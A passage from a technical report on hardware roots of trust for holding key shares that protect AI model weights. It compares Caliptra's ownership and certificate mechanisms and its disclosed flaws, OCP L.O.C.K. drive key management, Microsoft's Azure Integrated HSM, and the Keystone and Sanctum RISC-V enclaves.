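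Co-signing gives the owner a veto, but the owner can't run its own version of Caliptra's firmware without the chip maker's signature. The veto is useful only if the owner examines what it signs. According to CHIPS Alliance, the tools for the MCU's firmware support repeatable builds, so an owner can compile the public source and compare the result with the chip maker's image. The owner can't do this for code that the chip maker adds and keeps private. The veto doesn't cover the ROM or the circuit.

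### Device ownership transfer

Burning the owner's key hash into the fuses ties the chip to one owner, which makes it hard to resell. The device ownership transfer specification by Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, avoids this with two replaceable keys, one that approves firmware and another that locks the first in place.

Caliptra's version stores the two public keys in ordinary flash, together with a tag that reveals any alteration. CHIPS Alliance describes how the chip derives the key for this tag, which in simplified form is:

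```
tag key = KDF(chip secret, fuse count)
```

Suppose the fuse count starts at 0. Locking the owner's keys raises it to 1, and the tag depends on that value. Unlocking raises the count to 2, so if someone later restores the old record, its tag no longer matches. The reference design provides 256 fuse bits and uses one per change, enough for about 128 cycles of locking and unlocking.

OpenTitan requires the current Owner or the Creator to approve a new Owner. Hillier and Zhang instead use "trust on first use", in which whoever first installs keys on an unowned chip becomes its owner. A thief in the supply chain or a compromised server management controller could install keys before the buyer does. The buyer should therefore check which owner keys the chip reports when it arrives.

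The chip maker can also remove the owner, to repair a chip whose owner has lost the unlocking key. CHIPS Alliance calls the chip maker's override key the most privileged key in the system. In the reference ROM, an override can start when the ownership record is missing or damaged, which a malicious operator could cause by erasing the flash. The chip sends out 48 random bytes, checks the chip maker's signatures over them and, if they are valid, returns to an unowned state.

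An override does not expose a stored share if the release program encrypted it under a key that depends on the owner's key. The new owner's firmware derives a different key and cannot decrypt the share.

An attacker with the chip maker's override and firmware-signing keys could remove the developer as owner, install their own firmware and ask the dealer for a replacement share. LDevID does not depend on the owner's key, so it stays the same after the override, and a dealer who checks only LDevID would send the share. The dealer also has to check the owner's key in the AliasFMC certificate.

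Hillier and Zhang let chip makers decide whether to offer a switch that disables the override. If an owner uses the switch and then loses the unlocking key, the chip may be beyond repair. The owner also relies on the chip maker for the chip secret in the formula above, because CHIPS Alliance lets the integrator decide how to construct that secret in Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1.

### Certificates from the owner or tenant

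A chip normally requests a certificate by sending a certificate signing request (CSR), which contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The signature proves that the sender has the private key, but not that the key is inside a chip. The Attested CSR adds evidence of where the key is. Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD plan to present it at the Open Compute Project's summit on October 15, 2026, according to CHIPS Alliance.

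An earlier draft from the Open Compute Project calls it an envelope-signed CSR. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* explains how a Caliptra chip would handle one. The messages travel over SPDM, a protocol that server components use to exchange certificates and measurements:

1. The chip attests to the owner with the chip maker's certificate.
2. The owner requests a CSR for the LDevID key and sends a random number.
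3. Caliptra's runtime firmware puts the CSR and the random number into a message and signs it with the AliasRT key.
4. The owner checks the message and issues its own certificate for LDevID.
5. The owner installs that certificate in a separate slot on the chip and uses it for later attestations.

The chip also has a slot for a tenant, which could be a model developer who rents the machine. The tenant can choose which of the chip's keys to certify. If it certifies the AliasFMC key, the certificate stops working when someone changes the owner's key or Caliptra's first firmware program, because either change produces a different AliasFMC key. So the tenant learns of a change of control, including an override by the chip maker. Restoring the old configuration makes the certificate work again, so the tenant still needs a revocation list to ban a chip permanently.

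An owner that issues its own certificates has to trust the chip maker's certificate authority only during enrollment. As with OpenTitan, someone who later steals the chip maker's certificate key cannot use it to impersonate chips the owner has already enrolled, but could still get a fake chip enrolled if the owner has no other evidence that the chip is genuine.

Before and after enrollment, the owner also has to trust the ROM, the circuit and the runtime firmware that signs the CSR. An attacker who took over that firmware could make it sign a message attesting to a key held elsewhere.

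As of August 2026, the Attested CSR used vendor-defined SPDM messages. CHIPS Alliance expected SPDM 1.5 to include it and open roots of trust such as Caliptra to adopt it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a chip on sale supports the Attested CSR. The Open Compute Project's draft also puts revocation out of scope, and its section on confidential computing was still blank in January 2026.

### The benefits of a shared design

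Caliptra's founders wanted a block that many companies could examine and improve together. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Google's Partha Ranganathan argued that the companies could then trust the same block across different chips.

NCC Group's review of Caliptra before version 1.0 supports this argument. The reviewers found a high-risk flaw in the ROM code that verifies firmware. If the chip containing Caliptra were malicious, it could use the flaw to interfere with the check. Buyers of a proprietary root of trust may never learn of such a flaw. According to CHIPS Alliance, the Caliptra project also issues its own public vulnerability records, so integrators and buyers can see which versions are affected.

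If a server's processor, GPU and storage controller all contain Caliptra, a share holder can read their certificates and measurements with largely the same code, which makes its release program shorter and easier to check. If the owner issues the certificates, the program can also use one root key instead of one for each chip maker.

Under the three-quarters rule, three of the four founders (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) have to agree to a major technical decision. Their committee also decides how the project is run and who may use the Caliptra trademark. According to Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process*, a large change needs a written proposal, a discussion in the consortium and the committee's approval.

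None of the four founding companies can push through a major change alone, but two together can block one. An outside model developer can join meetings but has no vote. More importantly for a key share, the votes concern the published design and do not give Google or Microsoft any control over AMD's layout, fuses or signing keys.

### Why Caliptra does not count as another share holder

Caliptra is on the same die as the processor it measures, and it relies on a signal from the surrounding circuit to determine whether the chip is in production or open for debugging. A dishonest chip maker could have the circuit signal the production state while leaving another path to Caliptra's secrets. The specification's threat analysis includes no defense against this and makes the chip maker responsible for protecting the manufacturing process.

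If a developer with a 2-of-3 threshold puts one share in a confidential virtual machine and a second in a Caliptra-protected program on the same AMD processor, AMD can recover the model key. The developer gains some protection against an attacker who breaks only the virtual machine, but none against AMD or its foundry. The same problem arises with OpenTitan's Darjeeling block in a Rivos processor.

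Moving the second share to an NVIDIA GPU with Caliptra would leave each chip maker with only one share. But the two chips could then contain the same Caliptra ROM, and one error in it would affect both.

The project disclosed such an error on August 4, 2026. When Caliptra updates its firmware, the ROM checks the new image in a protected staging area and then loads it. The ROM failed to confirm that the image was there, so an attacker could place it elsewhere and change it between the check and the load. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835*, Caliptra would keep reporting the hash of the original image. A remote share holder would see an approved hash and release its share.

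The flaw affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) rates it medium (5.7 out of 10). An attacker must first take over the MCU's firmware, which differs between chip makers, although several may build on the same development kit. The MCU also needs access to unprotected memory that Caliptra can reach, so some chip makers' designs may block the attack. In chips that don't block it, a firmware update cannot correct the ROM. No product is publicly confirmed to contain version 2.1, so the flaw may affect few or no chips in service.

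Other flaws in the shared code have different consequences for a key share:

- A debug-unlock error lets someone with access to a chip maker's unlock-signing service open a chip other than the intended one. It affects ROM versions in both the 2.0 and 2.1 series, but OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) limits the damage to chips with the same unlock authority. An attacker could not use one chip maker's service to open another's chips.
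- An encryption error in the runtime firmware can leave the first part of a message out of its authentication tag, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026). An attacker could alter an encrypted share unnoticed, which might prevent recovery of the model key but would not reveal the share.
- Missing address checks in runtime firmware 2.1.0 let a privileged local attacker stop the service. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* notes that any further effect depends on how the chip maker integrated Caliptra.

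A Caliptra chip can still be a useful additional holder if it comes from a different company. For example, ASPEED's server management controller could hold a share that AMD cannot read, if it had a release program. That independence would come from ASPEED's separate manufacturing and signing keys, and a proprietary root of trust in the same controller would also provide it.

A Caliptra chip and an Earl Grey chip still have some circuit design in common. Trippel and colleagues note that the life-cycle controller in Caliptra's subsystem, which determines when debugging is possible, is based on OpenTitan's. An error in the original circuit could therefore expose the key share on each chip.

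## Open key management in drives and servers: OCP L.O.C.K. and Azure Integrated HSM

Caliptra's core has no program for releasing keys to outside machines, but version 2.1 can manage a storage drive's keys through an extension called OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management). The extension also lets outside parties decide whether the drive can decrypt its contents. Microsoft puts a different key-managing chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, in its servers and has published the chip's firmware. Each system performs some of the functions required of a device that holds a key share.

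### How a drive gets its media key

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores under a media encryption key, which the drive maker's firmware usually manages. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) introduced L.O.C.K. because drive makers' implementations vary in quality, are tedious to audit and are very hard to fix after deployment. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), cloud companies generally distrust the drives' erase functions and destroy old drives instead.

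With L.O.C.K., the drive's firmware runs on the MCU and never sees the media key. It has to ask Caliptra to load the key into the encryption engine, the circuit that encrypts data on its way to storage. Caliptra needs several secrets to do so:

- The hard epoch key, which Caliptra derives from its device secret and a random seed in the fuses.
- The soft epoch key, a random value that the drive's firmware keeps in flash.
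- The data protection key, which the data's owner controls, for example with a password.
- Any number of party keys, each of which requires the consent of another party.

In simplified form, Caliptra combines them as follows:

```
hard epoch key  = KDF(device secret, fuse seed)
epoch key       = KDF(hard epoch key, soft epoch key)
wrapping secret = KDF(epoch key, data protection key,
                      party key 1, party key 2, ...)
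```

It then creates the media key and loads it after each restart:

1. Caliptra's firmware draws a random 512-bit media key.
2. It encrypts the media key under a key specific to the chip, then encrypts the result under the wrapping secret.
3. The drive's firmware stores the doubly encrypted key.
4. After a restart, the drive's firmware supplies the other secrets, and Caliptra recomputes the wrapping secret.
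5. Caliptra removes the outer layer of encryption. Its hardware removes the inner layer and puts the media key in the key vault, where firmware cannot read it.
6. The hardware copies the media key into the encryption engine, which loses it when the power goes off.

The inner layer protects the media key from an attacker who takes over Caliptra's firmware. The outer layer uses AES-GCM, and the hardware cannot distinguish encryption from decryption in that mode, so the attacker could submit the encrypted key for encryption and get the plain key back. The inner layer uses AES-ECB, in which the two operations differ, and the hardware sends the result of every decryption under the chip's key to the vault.

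Caliptra's firmware can still read a random media key when the key is first generated. A drive can avoid this exposure by having Caliptra derive the media key from the wrapping secret instead.

The open design does not cover the encryption engine, which each drive maker designs itself. Nothing in Caliptra would prevent that engine from leaking the media key. CHIPS Alliance expects each product to be reviewed under the S.A.F.E. program to check that the maker has integrated L.O.C.K. correctly.

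### Access keys from several parties

Suppose a model developer rents a server and wants its drive to stay locked unless the developer agrees to open it. The developer runs a key service elsewhere, which works with the drive as follows:

1. The drive offers a public key with a certificate signed by Caliptra. The key service checks the certificate chain, which identifies the chip and its Caliptra firmware.
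2. The service encrypts a secret, called the access key, to that public key and sends it through the host, which cannot read it.
3. Caliptra decrypts the access key and generates a random party key. It encrypts the party key under a key derived from the access key and both epoch keys, and the drive's firmware stores the result.
4. After each restart, the service has to send the access key again. Caliptra uses it to unlock the party key, which it then re-encrypts under a temporary key that disappears at power-off.
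5. The drive's firmware has Caliptra mix the party key into the wrapping secret.

The drive is therefore the requester in this exchange, and the key service acts as a holder of a key share. The developer cannot install a release rule in the drive because the drive maker writes the firmware, but the developer's own key service can apply any rule before it sends the access key.

L.O.C.K. needs every party's access key, so three parties form a 3-of-3 scheme, and losing any one key makes the data unreadable. A developer who wants a 2-of-3 threshold could use a single access key and split it among three holders with Shamir's scheme. The developer's key service would then have to combine two shares before sending the access key to the drive.

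The developer also has to trust the drive's firmware, because L.O.C.K. can create a media key without any party keys for compatibility with older storage standards. Malicious firmware could complete the exchange with the developer's service and then encrypt the data under a media key that doesn't depend on the developer's party key. Caliptra's test confirms which access key opens a party key, but not which data the party key protects.

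The ROM flaw that the Caliptra project disclosed in August 2026 could expose access keys. Caliptra's firmware handles these keys in ordinary memory, so altered firmware running under an approved hash could copy them.

### Checking that a drive has been erased

Every media key on the drive depends on both epoch keys, so erasing either one makes all the data unreadable. The soft epoch key is stored in flash, where a laboratory might recover traces of it after erasure. The seed of the hard epoch key is stored in one of 4 to 16 fuse slots of 256 bits each. The drive erases a slot by blowing all 256 bits, which leaves them identical.

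A hard erase and the report that confirms it work like this:

1. The drive's firmware erases the soft epoch key and clears the encryption engine.
2. It blows every bit of the current fuse slot, and the drive restarts.
3. The MCU's ROM reports the state of the slot to Caliptra before Caliptra loads any changeable firmware.
4. The drive's owner sends 16 random bytes. Caliptra signs a report that contains those bytes, the state of both epoch keys and the number of hard erasures left.
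5. To reuse the drive, its firmware writes a new random seed into the next slot.

The signed report is stronger evidence for the hard epoch key than for the soft one. The drive's firmware supplies the soft key's state, so an attacker who controls that firmware can falsify the state. The hard key's state comes from the MCU's ROM, which the attacker cannot change, though the owner still has to trust the drive maker that wrote the ROM. As of February 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, was still developing the report's format.

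Replacing key shares improves security only if the holders destroy their old shares. A holder that keeps its encrypted share on an L.O.C.K. drive could use an attested erase to prove that the old record is unreadable. However, the erase also destroys everything else on the drive and doesn't affect copies made elsewhere. At one replacement a month, a drive with 16 slots would run out of hard erasures after 16 months.

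### The media key and the weights key

If a developer encrypts model weights with the weights key and stores them on an L.O.C.K. drive, the drive encrypts them again with the media key.

Someone who steals the drive can copy the soft epoch key and the wrapped media key from flash, but cannot unlock the media key without the developer's access key. L.O.C.K. is meant to protect the media key even if the thief also has the drive maker's firmware-signing key.

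An unlocked drive decrypts whatever the host reads, so its encryption does not protect the weights from the operator of the running server. The operator gets the developer's encrypted file, which only the weights key protects. If the developer had relied on the drive's encryption alone, the operator could copy the plain weights.

| | Drive's media key | Share of the weights key |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Data on one drive | Nothing without enough other shares |
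| Where it goes | The drive's encryption engine | An attested virtual machine |
| Main threat it addresses | Theft or disposal of the drive | An operator or intruder on a running server |

L.O.C.K. has no command that sends a media key to another machine, and it does not check the attestation of the machine that reads the data. A drive with L.O.C.K. therefore protects stored weights but does not count as a holder of a key share.

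### Drive makers and products

CHIPS Alliance (2025) credits Microsoft with developing L.O.C.K. in collaboration with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. The specification also acknowledges engineers from Micron and includes a commitment to L.O.C.K. in storage products for Google and Microsoft.

Version 1.0 of the specification dates from September 2025, before anyone had written the Caliptra firmware for it. The RTL followed in October. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), which standardizes how a host passes several parties' access keys to a drive, came out on April 27, 2026. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance announced a talk by Samsung engineers on their experience with "ongoing compliance efforts" for FIPS certification.

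As of early October 2026, there was no clear public confirmation that any drive with L.O.C.K. was shipping. A drive controller that includes Caliptra does not necessarily support L.O.C.K., which requires the Caliptra subsystem, version 2.1 or later.

### Azure Integrated HSM

Cloud companies usually run hardware security modules as a central service. A program can send each operation to that service over the network, which is slow, or have the service release the key into the program's own memory, where it is less protected. *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation* (Russinovich, 2024) announced a Microsoft chip that avoids both problems by sitting in the server and using keys on a program's behalf without revealing them. Each workload gets its own partition of the chip. Microsoft planned to install it in every new server from 2025, and Kelly described it that year as a "key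 cache" beside the central service.

The chip supports TDISP, a protocol that connects a device to a confidential virtual machine without requiring trust in the hypervisor. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and firmware, the two encrypt their connection, and the device locks its settings so that the hypervisor cannot alter them. The virtual machine could then use keys that neither the host nor the virtual machine's own software could copy.

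Customers could not yet use the chip this way in May 2026. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview* listed confidential virtual machines as unsupported. The HSM worked only with Trusted Launch virtual machines, which verify their boot process but do not protect their memory from the hypervisor. The machine also had to run Windows on Azure's v7 generation of AMD servers and have at least eight virtual cores. Linux support was "coming soon", as it had been in Microsoft's September 2025 preview.

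The Azure Integrated HSM may not yet be certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which requires strong tamper resistance. Microsoft's documentation describes the chips as meeting that level, but the company's *Enforcing trust and transparency* (2026) calls the HSM "engineered to meet" it and links to NIST's list of modules still in the validation process. A buyer should treat Level 3 as a target until NIST issues a certificate.

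### Open firmware on a closed chip

On April 30, 2026, Microsoft announced its plan to open the HSM. The first version of the announcement referred to opening the HSM "hardware", but Microsoft later removed that word.

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firmware | Published by April 30 |
| Independent audit report (S.A.F.E.) | Published by April 30 |
| Driver and software stack | Planned in April; Microsoft referred to published drivers and software by July |
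| Open Compute Project workgroup | Planned in April, to cover architecture, protocols, firmware and hardware |
| RTL and layout | Not part of the April release |

In its July description, Microsoft mentions "published firmware, drivers, and software components", which suggests that at least part of the software was published after the firmware. Microsoft does not mention the chip's RTL there.

The Azure Integrated HSM firmware builds on Project Cerberus, a root of trust for servers. According to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, a RISC-V processor handles secure boot and attestation, an Arm processor handles cryptography and key management, and three more Arm cores move data. Anyone can download the code, check it for mistakes and build the complete firmware image.

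It is harder to verify that a particular server runs this code. On April 30, the repository had no numbered releases, but the audit report was filed under version 3.4.6.7. A customer would need to know which source revision produced the audited version, whether compiling that revision gives an identical image, and whether the image's hash matches the one in the chip's attestation.

Even a matching hash would not verify the circuit. Unlike Earl Grey, the Azure HSM has no public RTL that a laboratory could compare with the chip's netlist.

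### Could the Azure HSM hold a share?

Azure Integrated HSM keeps keys from leaving the chip, but a holder of a key share has to release its share to the right machine. Microsoft's documentation lists fixed operations such as AES decryption, RSA signing and key derivation, and doesn't describe a way for customers to add their own rule for releasing a key. A customer could write such a rule into the public firmware, but Microsoft would have to run the modified version in its servers.

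A virtual machine could hold the share instead and use the HSM to protect it. It would check the requester's attestation and then have the HSM decrypt the share. But the decrypted share would enter the virtual machine's memory, which the hypervisor can read as long as the HSM works only with Trusted Launch. The HSM also loses its keys at every reboot, so another service would have to store the decryption key permanently. If that service were Azure Key Vault, an intruder who took over the customer's administrator account might be able to change who can use the key.

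If Microsoft added a release program, the HSM would be independent of AMD but not of Microsoft. A developer could then use a 2-of-3 threshold, with one share in the HSM, one in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor in Azure and one on an Earl Grey chip in the developer's own building. A remote attacker who broke AMD's isolation would get only one share.

However, Microsoft designs the HSM, controls its firmware and operates the server, so it could obtain the HSM's share and would then need only one more. Microsoft also has physical access to the AMD processor, and physical attacks such as TEE.fail work against that processor's isolation. Moving the third share from the Earl Grey chip to Azure Key Vault would give Microsoft control of two shares without attacking the AMD processor.

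## Sanctum and Keystone: enclaves built on RISC-V

A developer cannot install its own release program in Caliptra's core or Microsoft's HSM, because other companies control the firmware. An enclave can run any program, so it could apply any release rule the developer writes. But the enclaves on most servers depend on closed parts of the processor. *Sanctorum* (Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues, 2018) points out that Intel's SGX consists mainly of undocumented microcode, which outsiders cannot easily inspect.

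### Sanctum's small monitor

Sanctum, a RISC-V processor design from MIT, moves most of this work into a small program called a security monitor, which has the highest privileges on the machine. Anyone can read the monitor, and the machine's owner can patch or replace it. Sanctorum is the monitor written for Sanctum.

The operating system still decides which program gets which memory and when it runs. Sanctorum only checks these decisions and rejects any that would give two programs the same memory, so it can be far smaller than an operating system. Its design follows a formally verified specification, but nobody had verified its code when Lebedev and colleagues wrote their paper.

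Sanctum also protects against attacks through the cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. A spy program can fill part of a shared cache, let the enclave run, and then time its own reads. The slow reads show which data the enclave displaced, which can reveal what the enclave was doing.

The hardware changes in Sanctum support page coloring, which divides the larger shared cache. A page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that share a part have the same color. If the enclave and the operating system have pages of different colors, neither can displace the other's data from the cache. Programs take turns on the processor cores and their small private caches, and the monitor clears these caches at each switch. Sanctum does not protect against someone who tampers with the memory chips.

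### How Keystone separates memory

Keystone, from the University of California, Berkeley, keeps the idea of a small monitor but does not need a special processor. Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019), in *Keystone*, built it on three standard RISC-V privilege modes:

- Machine mode, the most privileged, runs the security monitor.
- Supervisor mode runs the operating system and, inside each enclave, a small runtime.
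- User mode runs applications, both inside and outside enclaves.

The monitor isolates enclaves with physical memory protection (PMP). Each core has its own set of PMP entries, which only machine-mode code can change. An entry specifies a range of addresses and whether less privileged code may read, write or execute there. If several entries cover an address, the lowest-numbered one applies. If no entry covers it, the processor denies access.

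Suppose a machine has 4,096 MiB of memory, a 2 MiB monitor and one 64 MiB enclave. The monitor sets three of the core's 16 entries:

| Entry | Memory it covers | While the operating system runs | While the enclave runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor, 0–2 MiB | No access | No access |
| 1 | Enclave, 1,024–1,088 MiB | No access | Read, write, execute |
| 15 | Everything, 0–4,096 MiB | Read, write, execute | No access |

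If the operating system tries to read address 1,030 MiB, entries 1 and 15 both match. Entry 1 has priority, so the processor blocks the read, even though entry 15 would allow it. At 2,000 MiB, only entry 15 matches, and the read succeeds.

To start the enclave on a core, the monitor opens that core's entry 1 and closes its entry 15. Code on the core can now read memory at 1,030 MiB but not at 2,000 MiB. When the enclave stops, the monitor reverses both changes. Entry 0 stays closed throughout, so neither the operating system nor the enclave can read the monitor's keys. Other cores have their own entries, so the operating system can keep running on them without access to the enclave.

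This scheme depends on the circuit that checks the entries. Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection*, proved that the checker in Rocket Chip, an open processor design, follows the rules in the RISC-V manual. The checker is only 48 lines of source code, and the proof ran in 41 seconds. However, the proof covers only the default configuration and leaves out both the monitor and the hardware that translates addresses. The translation hardware stores recent translations, which could let a program bypass a newly closed entry, so Keystone clears them whenever it changes a core's permissions.

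### An enclave from creation to destruction

Lee and colleagues and Keystone's documentation describe the following sequence:

1. **Create.** The operating system picks a continuous block of memory and loads the runtime, the application and their page tables, which map the program's addresses to physical memory. The monitor checks that the block does not overlap its own memory or another enclave's. It then closes the block with a PMP entry on every core.
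2. **Measure.** The monitor checks the page tables and hashes the contents of the pages, their virtual addresses and the enclave's settings.
3. **Enter.** The operating system asks to run the enclave. The monitor switches the permissions on one core and jumps to the enclave's starting point.
4. **Leave.** The enclave exits, or a timer interrupts it. The monitor saves its state, clears the core and switches the permissions back.
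5. **Destroy.** The monitor overwrites the block with zeros, frees the PMP entry and returns the memory.

The monitor closes the block before hashing it, so the operating system cannot alter the program afterward. But the operating system can keep the enclave from running or destroy it at any time, so it can prevent a release, as Earl Grey's host can.

### The runtime and the attestation reports

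The runtime acts as a small operating system inside the enclave. Lee and colleagues wrote one called Eyrie and adapted seL4, an existing microkernel, as another. Because the runtime manages the enclave's page tables, the host cannot learn which pages the program is using by watching page faults, unlike with SGX.

The enclave has no network or disk access of its own. Its runtime exchanges data with a program on the host through a shared buffer, which needs another PMP entry. The host can put anything in this buffer, so the enclave has to check every answer it receives.

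Keystone's *Attestation* describes two signed reports that the monitor supplies. The device's root key signs the first, which contains the monitor's hash and public attestation key. The attestation key signs the second, which contains the enclave's hash and up to 1 KB of data that the enclave chooses. To verify the reports, a remote party needs the device's public key and the expected hashes of the monitor and the enclave.

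The company that operates the machine normally compiles and installs the monitor, so the monitor's hash is important evidence. A developer can check that hash by compiling the public source, but obtaining the enclave's hash takes more manual work. The documentation suggests running the enclave in an emulator and recording the hash it reports.

These hashes describe the programs at launch, so they don't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the enclave. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) adds a second enclave that uses the processor's event counters to check whether the first is following a valid path through its code. This worked well for short, simple stretches of code but detected few attacks in long or complex ones.

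### Sealing a share to one device and one program

An enclave's memory disappears when the machine restarts, so a share holder has to store its share on an untrusted disk. Keystone's *Data-Sealing* describes how the enclave gets an encryption key for this purpose. In simplified form:

```
monitor key = KDF(device key, H(monitor))
sealing key = KDF(monitor key, H(enclave), key ID)
```

The sealing key stays the same after a restart as long as the device, the monitor and the enclave do.

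Every input to these formulas except the device key can be public, and none corresponds to OpenTitan's random Owner seed. A chip maker that kept a copy of the device key could therefore compute the sealing key and decrypt a stolen file containing the share.

As with keys from OpenTitan's attestation chain, an update to the monitor or the enclave makes the stored share unreadable. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround as taking the data out unencrypted and loading it into the new version. The paper's toolkit, Keyfort, instead transfers the data securely, and adds about 750 lines of trusted code. With Keyfort, an update interrupts the enclave for about 10 milliseconds, and a move to another device takes about 0.7 seconds.

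For a share holder, having the dealer resend the share is safer than using a transfer mechanism, which lets whoever authorizes updates deliver the share to new code.

### Running a share-release program

The program would run as an ordinary application in the enclave. To give it a share, the dealer and the enclave would take these steps:

1. The enclave creates a key pair and has the monitor include the public key in its attestation report.
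2. The dealer checks both reports and encrypts the 32-byte share to that public key.
3. The enclave decrypts the share, encrypts it again under its sealing key and gives the result to the host to store.

Releases would then follow the same exchange as on Earl Grey, with the host passing the messages through the shared buffer. The enclave would get its 32 random bytes by calling the monitor's random number service four times.

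Lee and colleagues built a program with a similar structure, which counts the words in encrypted messages from a remote client. Its enclave code was about 165 lines, not counting the cryptographic library. A round trip with an empty message took 45,000 processor cycles, or 45 microseconds at 1 GHz. A release program would take longer because it also has to verify a chain of certificates.

The release count is as hard to protect here as on a Caliptra chip, because the host can restore an old copy of the sealed file that contains it. Lee and colleagues suggested keeping counters in the monitor's memory, but a power cut would erase them. The enclave would therefore need an Earl Grey chip or a remote service to keep the count.

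### Where the device key comes from

Keystone needs a device key that only the boot code and the monitor can access, but it cannot provide one itself. For testing, the project includes a fixed key pair in its bootloader's source code, so anyone can download the private key and sign a report for a monitor that does not exist.

On a properly provisioned chip, a root of trust would hold a unique device key. Each time the chip starts, the root of trust would hash the monitor and certify the monitor's attestation key before the monitor runs. The chip maker would have to install and certify the device key, which raises the same questions as it does for OpenTitan and Caliptra.

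As of 2025, no company had made a root of trust specifically for Keystone, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Keystone Enclave (QEMU + HiFive Unleashed)*. The maintainers offered to integrate an open one. OpenTitan's Darjeeling would be a natural candidate because it can supply the measured boot, protected key storage and random numbers that Keystone needs. But the root of trust and the enclave would then depend on the same chip maker, as they do in Rivos's processor.

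### Keystone's published measurements

Lee and colleagues counted between 12,000 and 15,000 lines of trusted code for an enclave, not including the application. The security monitor has 1,600 of these lines, and its optional features add 400. Cryptography, startup code and other basic functions add another 8,700. Eyrie has 1,800 lines in its smallest version and 3,600 with every feature. For comparison, operating systems and hypervisors have millions of lines, according to *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020).

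The main tests ran on SiFive's HiFive Unleashed, a development board with a four-core 1 GHz processor. This table compares enclaves with ordinary programs on the same board.

| Test | Effect of running in Keystone |
|---|---|
| Processor and memory benchmarks | Within 0.7% of normal speed, not counting startup and shutdown |
| Reading and writing files through the host | About 41% and 36% lower throughput |
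| Nine image-recognition models | From 3% faster to 7% slower |
| Small neural network on seL4 | 0.36% slower |
| Benchmarks with half the shared cache reserved for the enclave | Up to 128% slower |

File access is slow because the runtime copies all data through the shared buffer. A share holder reads and writes only a few hundred bytes, so this would barely affect it. Startup takes longer because hashing the enclave took about 2 million cycles per page. A 1 MiB release program has 256 pages of 4 KiB, so the monitor would need about half a second to hash it.

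The largest image-recognition model had 36.5 million parameters and used 384 MB of memory. A model with 500 billion parameters is almost 14,000 times as large. These results show that Keystone can run small models, but not that it can run the models whose weights a developer would protect with key shares.

Keystone also ran on the software emulator QEMU and on three open processor designs emulated on programmable chips. Pott and colleagues used a newer four-core board, the StarFive VisionFive 2. The HiFive board's processor uses the open RISC-V instruction set, but its design is closed. A developer who bought the HiFive board could read Keystone's source but not the RTL for the hardware that enforces its PMP rules.

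### Limits that matter for a share holder

The number of PMP entries limits how many enclaves can exist at once. In 2019, Lee and colleagues put the maximum at 16 entries per core. The monitor and the operating system use one each, which leaves 14. If every enclave needs one entry for its memory and another for its shared buffer, only seven enclaves fit. This would be a serious limit for a cloud company with hundreds of customers on a machine, but a machine that only holds key shares needs just one enclave.

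Physical attacks are a greater problem. PMP controls what programs can read, but an operator can attach equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory chips. Intel and AMD server processors encrypt the memory of their confidential virtual machines, while Keystone has no fast hardware encryption.

Keystone's optional software encryption runs the enclave in a small memory on the processor chip and encrypts pages before they leave it. This can be very slow. With 1 MB of on-chip memory, a sorting benchmark took about 269 times as long as normal, and another test had not finished after roughly ten hours. But two benchmarks that fit entirely in the on-chip memory ran at almost normal speed. A small release program could fit too, which would keep the decrypted share off the exposed wires between the processor and main memory.

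The monitor would also have to move onto the chip. It holds the key from which the enclave's sealing key is derived, so an operator who read the monitor's memory could decrypt the stored share. Lee and colleagues estimated that the monitor needs less than 150 KB and proposed changing the boot code to run it on the chip, but they had not made this change.

Protection against cache attacks is also optional and requires a cache that the monitor can divide. Keystone has no built-in defense against attacks that infer secrets from the timing of the enclave's operations. It also has none against speculative-execution attacks, which recover secret data from traces left when a processor runs instructions before establishing whether they are needed. Lee and colleagues therefore advise against using Keystone on processors that execute instructions out of order, which include most fast server processors.

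### How Penglai and CURE changed the design

Penglai addresses the shortage of PMP entries. Its monitor protects the page tables, so it can separate enclaves page by page without giving each one its own PMP entry. Wilde and colleagues report that Penglai also uses a tree of hashes to detect changes to memory and can start an enclave quickly by copying a prepared one. They describe it as designed for short-lived enclaves that keep no data between runs. A share holder has to keep its share for months, so the fast startup brings little benefit.

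CURE is closer to what a share holder needs. Each enclave has a label that stays the same across software versions, and the monitor records the enclave's version number and sealing keys. This lets the monitor reject an outdated version, as OpenTitan's ROM_EXT does for the Owner's bootloader. CURE also adds hardware that divides the cache and controls which enclave can use which device on the processor's internal connections.

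But CURE needs a modified processor, while Keystone runs on a standard one. Schneider and colleagues took an approach between these two to support accelerators and other devices. They changed how Keystone uses PMP so that an enclave can share memory with a device. This added about 600 lines of trusted code and made each switch 220 cycles longer. Their design assumes a remote attacker, so it does not protect against an operator with access to the machine.

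### Maintenance and use in 2026

The Confidential Computing Consortium, the Linux Foundation group that hosted Keystone, has voted to give the project emeritus status, apparently in 2026. This means Keystone is no longer an active consortium project, although it could be revived. In 2025, the maintainers were still trying to make Keystone ready for production. Their plans included standard attestation protocols and integration with a root of trust and memory encryption.

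Keystone's *Getting Started* recommends the software only for research, because it is neither mature nor formally verified. Researchers still use it, including Wilde, Pott and their colleagues in their 2026 work, but research use is not evidence that Keystone is ready for a data center.

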